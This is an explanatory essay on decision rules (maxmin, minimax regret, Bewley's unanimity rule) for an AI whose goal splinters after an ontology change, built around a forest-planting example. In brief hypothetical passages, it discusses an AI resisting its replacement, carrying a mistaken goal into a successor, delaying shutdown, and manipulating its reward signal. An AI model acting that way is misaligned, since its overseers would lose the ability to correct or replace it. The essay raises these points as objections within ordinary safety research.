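# Maxmin, minimax regret, alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity: decision rules for an AI unsure what its goal means

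## How an agent can be unsure what its own goal means

An artificial agent that plans ahead needs a model of the world to predict the outcomes of its actions, and a goal to rank those outcomes. Designers usually state the goal in the model's vocabulary. If the agent later learns a better model with a different vocabulary, it has to restate the goal. It may find several restatements that give the same rankings for everything it has encountered so far but lead to different choices about what to do next. The agent is then uncertain about its own goal, and observing more of the world may not help.

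Economists and statisticians have long studied how to choose when one can list the possibilities but has no trustworthy probabilities for them. Four of the rules they have studied, maxmin, minimax regret, alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity, also apply to an agent with conflicting interpretations of its goal. In the same situation, an agent following one rule may leave the world alone while an agent following another would commit most of its effort.

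### World models and utility functions

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) defines an agent's world model and its utility function. A world model is a pair (p, T), where p is a probability distribution linking hidden states to the observations they produce, and T gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the agent's action. Once the agent has a policy (a rule for choosing actions), the model assigns a probability to every possible course of events. A utility function u assigns a number to each course of events, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of u weighted by those probabilities. Either part can be wrong on its own. For example, a delivery drone with a harmless goal will still leave a package on a highway if its map labels the highway as the customer's address.

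The classical argument for describing preferences with numbers is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries over outcomes, has no cycles in its preferences, and does not reverse them abruptly when probabilities shift slightly. Suppose also that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers. Then there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The zero and unit of u are arbitrary, because au + b describes the same preferences for any positive a and any b. A score of 10 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same function.

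In Levine's setting, the model stays fixed and only the agent's belief about the current state changes. Real agents also revise the model itself, which is where the trouble with goals begins. Levine notes this complication but sets it aside.

### Carrying a goal across a change of model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave the problem a formal statement. An ontology, in this usage, is the stock of states and entities that a model contains. The paper imagines an agent schooled in classical physics whose goal is to hold a region of space at a set temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics. Its new model may contain no atoms at all, which leaves the utility function without an input. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis: the agent cannot plan towards its goal until it has worked out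 what the goal now refers to.

One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model of the world it uses. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, maximises the values in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them that the agent may try to manipulate.

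The paper's own proposal starts from an old ontology O₀, a new ontology O₁ and a utility function U defined on the states of O₀. The agent builds a map h from the new states to the old ones so that it can score new states with U. For each new state, h returns a probability distribution over old states. The translated goal is the composition U∘h, which gives each new state the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities.

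The agent searches for h together with a map k from old states to new ones, so that each model can be used in place of the other. For an action x, let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be its predicted effects in the old and new models. If the agent carries its belief from the new model into the old, predicts the effect of x there, and carries the result back, it should arrive close to what the new model predicts directly. In symbols, k T₀ˣ h should approximate T₁ˣ, and, in the other direction, h T₁ˣ k should approximate T₀ˣ. The two models should also yield similar predictions about sensor readings. De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and picks the pair of maps that minimises the total divergence.

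In a toy example of the method, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search from random starting points and found several local optima. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old. It mapped the new middle square to the second old square with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496. The translated goal gives utility 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, which matches intuition.

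If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second square from the left, the same map would have given the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. No observation supports that second value, which is a by-product of fitting one model to another, yet it enters the utility function exactly as a measured probability would. The agent could instead keep two translations, one in which the middle square counts and one in which it does not, and treat the choice between them as open. The local optima are another reason to keep more than one translation, since each is a different map and may yield a different translation. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, limited to one class of ontologies and intractable for large ones. Even in the corridor, the paper allows, with some stretching, a second reading in which the agent should stand one step short of the right end because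 the corridor is longer than it had thought.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the theoretical problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a drastic kind of crisis, in which better models don't contain the objects we value. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers an agent whose goal consists of specifications that should match objects in its learned model. If they match nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching.

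In a milder kind of case, the valued object still exists but turns out to have parts or varieties. The LessWrong article *ontology identification* imagines an agent built to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When the agent discovers nuclear physics, it ought to redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons. The article calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody has a candidate formula for it. The agent must then decide whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, since someone could know all the facts about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care. A University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), treats changes of granularity as one broad class in a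 family of problems that vary in difficulty and need different methods.

### Model splintering

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses "model splintering" for the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal, and "concept extrapolation" for extending those concepts past the breakdown. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he places these breakdowns on a continuum, from a car painted a new colour, which is plainly still a car, to changes of ontology so extreme that it is unclear what to do. A concept may have a single successor, as inertial mass did when relativity replaced Newton's physics, or several. The everyday notion of heat, for example, leads both to the physicist's temperature, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and to the neuroscience of how warmth feels.

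Splintering usually happens because a label covered several features that had always occurred together. Armstrong's group built an image test for this. In the training images, smiling faces are marked with the word "happy" and unsmiling faces with the word "sad", so a system can fit the labels using either the expression or the text. When it later encounters smiling faces marked "sad", it should detect that the two features have separated and produce several candidate meanings for the labels.

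A simpler task, in which each training image stacks two zeros or two ones, shows where the candidate interpretations come from. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any single curve of either digit would sort the training images equally well. Which features lead to different answers depends on the unlabelled images the system meets afterwards. If an image has a zero above a one, sorting by the top digit gives a different answer from sorting by the bottom digit, so the choice between them matters. New data can therefore reveal that the goal is ambiguous without showing which interpretation is right.

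Let q be the map that removes from a detailed description of a situation any details the old model lacked. A new reward function R* faithfully restates an old one, R, if R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every situation e that the old model covered. Many functions satisfy this condition, and so does any weighted average of two that do. The reward has splintered when two natural restatements assign different rewards to situations the agent may now face.

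### The forest example

The designers of an agent that manages a forest might tell it to maximise trees. In the agent's first model, a tree is a single kind of thing. The agent then learns some genetics, and its new model distinguishes stems, the trunks a surveyor would count, from genetically distinct individuals. The two counts agree in woodland that grew from seed, but they can differ for aspen, which sends up new stems from its roots, so a grove of many stems can be one organism.

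The old goal now has two translations, or ways of restating it as a utility function over the states of the new model. T1 counts stems and T2 counts individuals. Together they form the candidate set, the translations that the agent still regards as possibly correct. The agent is considering a plan to plant cloned aspen on ground where a few seed-grown trees now stand. The plan is worth +10 under T1. Under T2 it is worth -2, because copies of one individual replace distinct ones. The status quo, in which the agent leaves the forest alone, is worth 0 under both. The agent can put any share a of its effort into the plan, from 0 to 1, for a value of 10a under T1 and -2a under T2. Comparing these numbers assumes that stems and individuals can share a scale, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not establish.

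When several extrapolations remain, Armstrong suggests a conservative mix of them. He relies on human preferences tending to have diminishing returns. Few people could say how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but most of the answers they might give lead to a world with both art and people. One method he offers is to add up the logarithms of the candidate values. He says on AXRP that conservative combination is "more a placeholder than a full method".

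In the forest example, the placeholder makes the agent's decision depend on a constant c that neither the goal nor the evidence determines. Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so the agent must first add c to every score, which makes the status quo worth c under both translations. Maximising log(c + 10a) + log(c - 2a) then gives a = c/5, for any c up to 5. The agent therefore puts a fifth of its effort into cloning if c = 1 and all of it if c = 5.

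Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised a different difficulty. Suppose one extrapolation of a person's wishes is that their bank balance should always be high, and another is that it should be high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low from then on. Past that length the two are exact opposites, so mixing them can't produce a compromise. Armstrong accepts that mixing fails for strictly opposed values, such as prizing suffering and prizing flourishing, though he points out that a goal of making paperclips combines quite easily with human flourishing. But he would ignore an extrapolation that flips for no reason suggested by the evidence. This reply leaves much of the problem to an earlier stage, where the agent decides which translations to admit. T1 and T2 would both be admitted, because each is an ordinary reading of what the designers meant by "tree". They conflict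 over cloned aspen but agree about planting seedlings.

### Why more data may not settle the matter

Gathering more evidence may not tell the agent which translation of its goal is correct, as research on reward learning shows. In reward learning, a system infers a reward function from people's behaviour or judgements. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) represents a source of data as a function f from reward functions to the data they would generate. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can separate R₁ from R₂. Let g be the function that turns a reward function into the output one wants, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), because both reward functions then give the same output.

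Suppose the designers in the forest example scored only seed-grown woodland. T1 and T2 would then fit their scores equally well, however many hectares they surveyed. The ambiguity matters because T1 recommends a = 1 and T2 recommends a = 0. It would not have affected this decision if the plan had been worth +10 under T1 and +3 under T2.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result about training. They call an environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every training condition. In such an environment, a training method that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective in new conditions. For example, a system trained to judge code from an engineer's labels, all of them accurate, may learn to predict either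 whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. These predictions differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to catch. The proof assumes that developers and agent share one set of variables. The forest agent does not meet this assumption, because it no longer models the world in the terms its designers used for their instruction.

A more hopeful result concerns concepts rather than goals. Two models can make identical predictions while using different internal variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows that the holder of one model can be sure that a variable in it is a function of the variables in the other if the variable meets two conditions. Separate parts of the observations must be independent of each other given the variable's value, and each part alone must be enough to determine that value. The paper's standard example is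 the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk provide no further information about another. Without further assumptions, no other kind of variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other model's variables.

This helps with the drastic kind of crisis, in which the valued object seems to vanish. It helps less with stems and individuals, because the theorem concerns observations on which the two models agree, while the forest agent's difficulty is with groves that its old model could not distinguish from ordinary woodland.

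The agent could also ask its designers, which might quickly settle the question in the forest case but will not always work. People who never thought about clones may have had no view for the agent to recover. *Ontology identification* adds that the agent must still be able to find its programmers in the new model, which is another translation problem.

### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

Econometricians have a precise account of this kind of ignorance. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample. Suppose, for example, that a survey records outcomes for 80% of patients, and 60% of those patients recovered. If nobody knows why the other outcomes are missing, the recovery rate among all patients lies somewhere between 48%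 (none of the missing patients recovered) and 68% (all of them did). Surveying a million more patients in the same way would not narrow the range. Econometricians call such a range the identified set, and the agent's candidate set is the equivalent for goals.

Researchers often respond by picking the simplest hypothesis that fits. Manski knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and argues that a decision maker can act sensibly without accepting any single hypothesis. Stronger assumptions would rule out more hypotheses but make the conclusions less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The forest agent faces the same trade-off. It could remove its doubt by assuming that its designers meant whatever is easiest to count, but it would then be using a convention about simplicity to settle a question of value.

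Much depends on whether the agent can attach probabilities to the candidates. Risk usually means that the probabilities are known, as in a bet on a fair die. Knightian uncertainty, which decision theorists also call ambiguity, means that there is no single trustworthy probability distribution. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that the difference affects choices. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both preferences, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

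An agent with two translations of its goal and no evidence favoring either is like a gambler betting on black without knowing how many of the urn's balls are black. The agent can give each translation a weight of one half, just as the gambler can suppose that the urn holds 30 black balls, but it would be choosing that weight by convention.

### Two yardsticks and a benchmark

Rules for such an agent can be compared on two measures, permitted action and forfeited value. Permitted action is the set of options the agent will choose over the status quo under a given rule or, where effort is divisible, the share of effort it commits to a plan. In the forest example, that share is a. Forfeited value is measured by regret, which is the value of the best available option under one translation minus the value of the option chosen. Under T1 the best option is a = 1, worth 10, so regret is 10 - 10a.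 Under T2 the best option is a = 0, worth 0, so regret is 2a. The two regrets can also be averaged under stated weights, and equal weights give 5 - 4a.

| Share of effort a | Value under T1 | Value under T2 | Regret under T1 | Regret under T2 | Average regret, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | -1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | -2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The natural benchmark is expected value, which treats the agent's doubt as ordinary risk. With equal weights, effort a has an expected value of ½(10a) + ½(-2a) = 4a, so the agent chooses a = 1 and gets 4 on average, with an average regret of 1. If the agent could learn the correct translation before acting, it would get 10 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5. Learning the translation is therefore worth at most 1 to the agent.

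Expected value is easier to defend here than the arbitrary weights suggest. If p is the weight on T1, the whole plan is worth 12p - 2, which is positive whenever p exceeds 1/6. The agent can therefore conclude that the plan has positive expected value without trusting the figure of one half, as long as it is confident that stems have a better than one-in-six chance of being what its designers meant.

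However, the recommendation switches from no cloning to only cloning as p rises past 1/6, and equal weighting can put p above or below 1/6 depending on how the agent lists the possible translations. Suppose "individual" turns out to have five slightly different definitions, and the plan is worth -2 under each. With equal weights over six translations, T1 gets a weight of 1/6, and the expected value of the plan falls from 4 to 0, although nothing about the forest or the designers' wishes has changed.

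The four rules start from the same candidate set and treat the disagreement within it differently:

- Under maxmin, the agent chooses the option whose worst expected value, over the candidate set or over a set of weights on it, is highest.
- Under minimax regret, it chooses the option whose largest regret over the candidate set is smallest.
- Under alpha-maxmin, it scores each option by alpha times its worst value plus (1 - alpha) times its best, and chooses the highest score.
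- Under smooth ambiguity, it puts each option's value under each translation through a concave function, takes the weighted average of the results, and chooses the highest.

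## Maxmin: judging each option by its worst translation

Maxmin is the oldest and most cautious of the four rules. It began in statistics, where the decision maker was unsure about a probability distribution rather than a goal. Economists later derived it from axioms about preference. Under this rule, the forest agent may refuse the cloning plan or commit to it fully, depending on which weights it allows on the two translations.

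### Wald's rule

The statistician Abraham Wald began studying the rule in 1939. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he considers an experimenter whose best decision depends on an unknown probability distribution F. For example, an inspector may have to accept or reject a batch of goods after testing a sample, without knowing what proportion of the batch is defective. Let δ be the experimenter's plan for what to test and what to do after each possible result. The risk r(F, δ) is the expected loss from following δ when F is the true distribution, including the cost of the tests.

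An experimenter with prior probabilities for the different distributions could choose the plan with the lowest average risk. Wald thought that in many problems these probabilities do not exist or the experimenter does not know them. A reasonable choice is then the plan whose largest risk, over all the distributions that might be true, is smallest, which Wald called the minimax solution. Economists call the rule maxmin because a loss is a negative utility, so minimizing the largest expected loss is the same as maximizing the smallest expected utility.

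Wald also described the problem as a game in which Nature picks F and the experimenter picks δ. He conceded that Nature hardly wants to maximise anyone's losses, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, since the experimenter doesn't know which F Nature picked. The analogy is weaker for the forest agent, because its designers chose the meaning of "tree" and presumably wanted the agent to succeed.

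Wald showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax plan is also the plan an expected-value maximiser would choose if it held the least favourable prior. This prior makes the best achievable expected value as low as possible. A maxmin agent may therefore act exactly like an expected-value maximiser with pessimistic beliefs.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Wald defended the rule as reasonable, and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler later showed which principles of preference lead to it. Their paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986) starts from a version of Daniel Ellsberg's problem with two urns. Each urn holds 100 balls, some red and some black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the subject knows nothing about the mix in urn B. A winning bet pays $100. People typically do not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather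 bet on urn A. As with the three-colour urn, no probabilities fit these choices, since red and black in urn B would each need a probability below one half, and the two must sum to one. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, nevertheless regarded such behaviour as deliberate and orderly.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, the subject has too little information to form a single prior for urn B, and therefore considers a set of priors and values each bet at its lowest expected utility over the set. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and the subject thinks the chance of drawing black from urn B is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet on black from urn B is then worth 0.4, and so is a bet on red, while either bet on urn A is worth 0.5.

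Expected utility theory rules out this pattern through von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, a condition on mixing. Suppose the subject is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red from urn B, and a fair coin decides which bet the subject holds. The chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so the coin toss removes the ambiguity. Independence implies that the coin toss is worth no more than either bet, even though it hedges against the ambiguity.

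Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with two weaker axioms. In their terms, an act is an option whose result can depend on the state of the world, and a constant act has the same result in every state.

- Certainty-independence: for any acts f and g, any constant act h, and any α strictly between 0 and 1, the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers αf + (1 - α)h to αg + (1 - α)h.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one alone.

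Mixing each of two bets with the same sure payment hedges neither, so it should not reverse the agent's preference between them. Mixing the bets with each other may provide a hedge, which an uncertainty-averse agent never dislikes.

The other axioms are the familiar requirements that the agent can compare any two acts, that its preferences are transitive and continuous, and that it never ranks an act below one that is no better in any state. All the axioms hold exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the agent ranks each act f by the minimum, over P in C, of the expected value of u(f) under P. The agent's choices determine C uniquely unless the agent is indifferent between all acts. Gilboa and Schmeidler published the result in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* in 1989.

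In the proof, certainty-independence ensures that adding a fixed amount to an act's utility in every state raises its value by that amount, and that doubling all its utilities doubles its value. Uncertainty aversion ensures that when the utilities of two acts are added state by state, the value of the resulting act is at least the sum of their separate values. Any monotonic measure of value with these properties is the minimum expected value over some set of probability distributions, and that set is C.

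### From probabilities to utility functions

The theorem involves one utility function and many probability distributions. The forest agent may have a single well-tested model of the forest, but it has two utility functions. It can take the minimum over the translations or, if it has some information about how plausible they are, over a set of admissible weightings. Using weightings gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula, with "the designers meant stems" and "the designers meant individuals" as the two states of the world.

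The justification does not carry over so easily to the forest agent. In the urn problem, $100 is worth the same whichever ball comes out, and every prior is applied to the same u. For the forest agent, a hillside of cloned aspen is worth 10 in one state and -2 in the other, so even an outcome it can predict perfectly is not a constant act. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) explicitly assume that the agent can rank any two options whose results do not depend on the state. Any gaps in its preferences must then come from doubt about probabilities and not from unsettled tastes, but the forest agent's tastes are unsettled. The theorem supports maxmin over translations only if the agent already has a common scale for them, including a common zero.

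### The forest plan and the size of the set

If such a scale exists and the agent allows every weighting of the two translations, the worst weighting for the plan puts all the weight on T2. The score of effort a is then -2a, which is highest at a = 0, so the agent does nothing. Its regret is 10 if its designers meant stems. The gain under T1 does not enter the score, so raising it from 10 to 10,000 would not change this choice.

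Suppose instead that the agent has some reason to put the weight on T1 between 0.3 and 0.7. The worst case for the plan is now a weight of 0.3, which gives 0.3 × 10 - 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 at full effort. The score of effort a is 1.6a, so the agent chooses a = 1.

| Weights allowed on T1 | Worst expected value of the full plan | Share of effort a | Average regret, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | -2 | 0 | 5 |
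| 0.1 to 0.9 | -0.8 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 only | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In general, let a plan gain G under T1 and lose L under T2, and let p be the lowest weight on T1 that the agent allows. The plan's worst expected value is pG - (1 - p)L, which is positive when p exceeds L/(G + L). In this example, the threshold is 2/12, or 1/6. An expected-value maximiser applies the same threshold to its single weight on T1. Raising G lowers the threshold towards 0 but never to 0, so a larger gain can make the plan acceptable to the maxmin agent when p is small, but not when p is 0.

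Wald's least favourable prior shows the same thing. If the agent allows every weighting, any weight on T1 of 1/6 or less is least favourable, because the agent's best option is then to leave the forest alone and get 0. If it allows only weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the least favourable is 0.3, and an expected-value maximiser with that weight would plant the aspen. Whether maxmin leads to paralysis therefore depends on which weights the agent allows.

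An agent that allows every weighting is at least unaffected by how finely it divides the translations. Splitting "individual" into five similar definitions, which upset the equal-weights calculation, leaves the minimum at -2a. But the agent is much more sensitive to a new translation that disagrees with the others. T1 and T2 both favour planting seedlings, but one more translation on which any planting spoils a natural forest would stop the agent from planting them.

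What maxmin recommends also depends on the available options. Suppose the agent could also thin the clonal groves to make room for seedlings, a job worth -2 under T1 and +10 under T2. Either job alone has a worst value of -2. If the agent puts half its effort into each, the result is worth 4 under both translations, and maxmin recommends it even when every weighting is allowed. This is the same kind of hedge as the coin toss between two bets on urn B.

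### Taylor's minimax agent

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed using maxmin over utility functions to build an AI with little impact on the world. She calls the rule minimax, as Wald did, and developed the idea on a visit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Let V be a set of utility functions that the designers believe contains the right one. Let π be the AI's policy, X the outcome, and O a set of observations that tells the AI which universe it is in. The AI follows the policy that maximises

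min over v in V of E[v(X) | O; π].

Without O, the AI might sacrifice one utility function in our universe to make up for sacrificing another in a universe it could equally have been in. Taylor also shifts each v so that its expected value is 0 if the AI shuts down immediately.

With this choice of zero, shutting down has a worst score of 0. Since the AI can always shut down, the policy it chooses must have a worst score of at least 0. Under every utility function in V, that policy therefore has an expected utility at least as high as shutting down. If the right function is in V, the designers have this guarantee without knowing which function it is or how likely each one is.

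The guarantee may be of little use, however. If V contains both v and -v, any policy that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, so no policy can have a worst score above 0, and the AI may be unable to do anything except shut down. The two readings of the bank-balance goal that Daniel Filan put to Armstrong would have this effect once the blockchain passed the critical length. Paralysis can also occur without exact opposites, as in the forest example.

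The guarantee also holds only relative to O. The designers may know something that O omits, and a policy that seems harmless to the AI may be harmful given what they know. Taylor does not expect people to be able to write down everything they remember. The zero point is also hard to calculate, because it depends on what people would do after a shutdown, including their chances of building a better AI. Taylor also sketches a version that learns about the right v from observations, but a detailed O would leave it little to learn.

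To make the AI pursue a favoured goal u while remaining cautious, Taylor has it maximise the minimum over V plus ε times the expected value of u, where ε is a small positive number. If u also has an expected value of 0 at shutdown, no function in V can lose more than ε times the expected gain in u, since shutting down would otherwise score higher.

In the forest example, if T1 is the favoured goal, the score is 10εa - 2a. The agent does nothing if ε is below 0.2 and commits fully if ε is above it. This is the L/(G + L) condition in another form. With two translations, adding ε times T1 to the minimum over all weightings leads to the same choices as requiring the weight on T1 to be at least ε/(1 + ε). When ε is 0.2, this minimum weight is 1/6. Choosing ε therefore decides how seriously to take the favoured translation, even though the formula contains no probabilities for translations.

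Taylor hoped that the added term would also help with a shutdown button. If people are less likely to press the button when u is the right goal, the AI has a reason to act more conservatively after they press it. For this to work, the AI must already understand that a press counts as evidence against u, and O must not make that evidence redundant. Even then, the AI may not switch off immediately. If it has lowered some of the functions in V while pursuing u, it may first raise the lowest ones again, which Taylor thought could be quite dangerous.

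A commenter on the proposal raised two objections. The first is that V may contain a mistaken utility function. If the AI predicts that people will notice the mistake and build a new AI without it, the old AI has an incentive to stop them or to put the mistaken function into the new system. Someone replied that the status quo already includes people building the later AI, so the minimax agent will not make things worse for the later AI's values than they would otherwise have been, provided that V contains those values. That condition may fail, because people might build the new AI precisely because V lacked the right function.

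The other objection was that a function with scores far below the rest would take up all the AI's attention. Setting every function to 0 at the status quo prevents the simplest form of this problem, but some functions may still be much harder to raise than others. Suppose one job adds 10 to T1 at full effort, another adds only 1 to T2, and neither affects the other translation. Maxmin equalises the two scores by putting 10/11 of the effort into the less productive job, which leaves both translations at about 0.91. The commenter suggested a rule that starts out closer to a simple sum and approaches maxmin as the AI's resources grow. Another suggestion was a soft minimum, which gives extra weight to low scores without letting the lowest score alone determine the choice.

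### Bewley's unanimity rule

Taylor's agent leaves the status quo only for an option that no utility function rates as worse. The economist Truman Bewley had built a theory of choice on a similar idea. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), which first circulated in 1986, drops the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of options. The remaining axioms again lead to a set of probability distributions, but the agent now prefers x to y only if x has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If x is better under some distributions and y under others, it has no preference. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the agent stays with the status quo unless it prefers an alternative.

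For the forest plan, Bewley's rule and maxmin agree. The plan is better than doing nothing under every admissible weight exactly when it is better under the lowest weight on T1, so both rules accept it when that weight exceeds 1/6. The rules can differ when several plans pass this test. Suppose one plan is worth 4 under T1 and 1 under T2, another is worth 2 under T1 and 3 under T2, and the agent allows every weighting. Maxmin selects the second plan, because its worst value is 2 and the first plan's is 1. Bewley's rule does not rank the two, so the agent could adopt either and then refuse to switch. Bewley accepts that this indeterminacy may be a defect in a theory but suspects that it is a real feature of how people decide.

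The rules also differ when the status quo is uncertain. Suppose an uninsured homeowner would lose 100 in a fire, believes the chance of one is between 1% and 5%, and can buy full insurance for 3. The worst expected loss without insurance is 5, so a maxmin homeowner buys insurance. Under Bewley's rule the homeowner declines, because insurance is a bad deal if the chance of fire is 1%. A maxmin homeowner who measured every outcome as a change from being uninsured would also decline. Taylor's agent measures outcomes this way, so it has the same inertia as Bewley's.

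Bewley stresses that inertia is compatible with rationality but does not follow from it. Inertia does prevent one kind of exploitation. An agent that picked arbitrarily among options it could not compare might go from A to B to C and back to A, paying a little at each step. An agent with inertia moves only when the new option is better under every distribution, so it cannot go in a circle.

Without inertia, unanimity restricts the forest agent very little. This version is now usually called maximality. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as permitting any option unless the agent prefers another to it. If the forest agent allows every weighting, any a from 0 to 1 is permissible, because T1 always favours more effort and T2 less. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare maximality with maxmin and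 note that both reduce to maximising expected utility when the set contains a single distribution.

### How unanimity leads to maxmin

Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler treat unanimity and maxmin as two parts of one account of choice. A choice is objectively rational, in their sense, if the decision maker can convince others that it is right. It is subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision maker that it is wrong. Unanimity represents the objective standard. It leaves many pairs of options unranked, but the decision maker still has to choose, so there must also be a complete ranking. Two conditions connect them:

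- Consistency: if f is objectively at least as good as g, then f is also subjectively at least as good as g.
- Caution: if g is uncertain, f is a constant act, and g is not objectively at least as good as f, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that both rankings then use the same utility function and the same set of distributions, given standard axioms for each ranking, including certainty-independence for the complete one. The objective ranking follows unanimity and the subjective ranking follows maxmin. Caution implies uncertainty aversion, which therefore no longer needs its own axiom. If the decision maker strictly prefers the constant act in the cases that Caution covers, certainty-independence is also unnecessary.

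In the forest example, the status quo is the constant act, with a value of 0 under both translations. If every weighting is admissible, the agent has no objective case for the cloning plan, because its value is negative under T2. Caution then favours leaving the forest alone. An agent follows maxmin if it favours the option whose value is certain whenever it has no objective case for the alternative.

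Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as essential but Caution as much more demanding. They acknowledge the common complaint that judging an act by its worst expected utility is unreasonable. An agent that keeps Consistency and drops Caution can still follow maxmin, but over a smaller set of distributions than the evidence allows. If it also accepts the full independence axiom, that set shrinks to a single distribution and the agent maximises expected value.

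The forest agent could therefore accept that its evidence rules out no weighting, act on weights between 0.3 and 0.7, and plant the aspen without contradicting that evidence. Its choice of range would not come from the evidence. Gilboa and colleagues add that even what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, like a statistician's choice of significance level.

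## Minimax regret: judging each option by its largest missed gain

Minimax regret counts the gain that the forest agent misses by refusing the cloning plan, which maxmin leaves out when every weighting is allowed. An option's regret under a translation is its shortfall from the best available option under that translation. The agent finds each option's largest regret across all translations, then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

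### Savage's two meanings of loss

The rule comes from *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), the statistician Leonard Savage's review of Wald's book. Savage pointed out that "loss" could mean either negative income, so that earning 3 is a loss of -3, or the shortfall from the most that the decision maker could have earned in that state of the world. The two meanings agree only when the best possible income is 0 in every state. Minimising the largest loss in the first sense is maxmin, which Savage called "ultra-pessimistic". He added that in some problems a statistician who followed maxmin would act as if completely ignorant, however much evidence came in. He preferred to minimise the largest loss in the second sense, which economists now call regret. He shares the credit for the rule with the economist Jürg Niehans.

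Savage thought that a person acting alone did not need the rule, because they could use their own probabilities. He recommended it for groups whose members must act together but disagree about the world, because it limits how bad the group's choice can look to any one member. T1 and T2 can stand in for two such members. By 1961 Savage had lost confidence in the idea as a basis for statistics and was calling the minimax theory "an acknowledged failure".

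Regret compares options under one translation at a time, so anything that affects every option equally cancels out. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give an example from British energy planning. If many homes switch to hydrogen heating, the country will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure however many power stations it builds. A planner who minimised the largest total cost might choose the number of power stations because of that expense, while one who minimised the largest regret would ignore it.

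Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the largest cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the largest regret gave 0.329. The best possible average, from always choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, was 0.325, so the regret rule did only slightly worse than the best in this simple setting.

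### How much aspen to plant

In the forest example, putting a share a of the effort into cloning gives a regret of 10(1 - a) under T1 and 2a under T2. As a rises, the first falls and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Setting 10(1 - a) = 2a gives a = 10/12, or about 0.83, with a regret of about 1.67 under both translations. For any plan that gains G under T1 and loses L under T2, the share that minimizes the largest regret is G/(G + L), and that regret is GL/(G + L).

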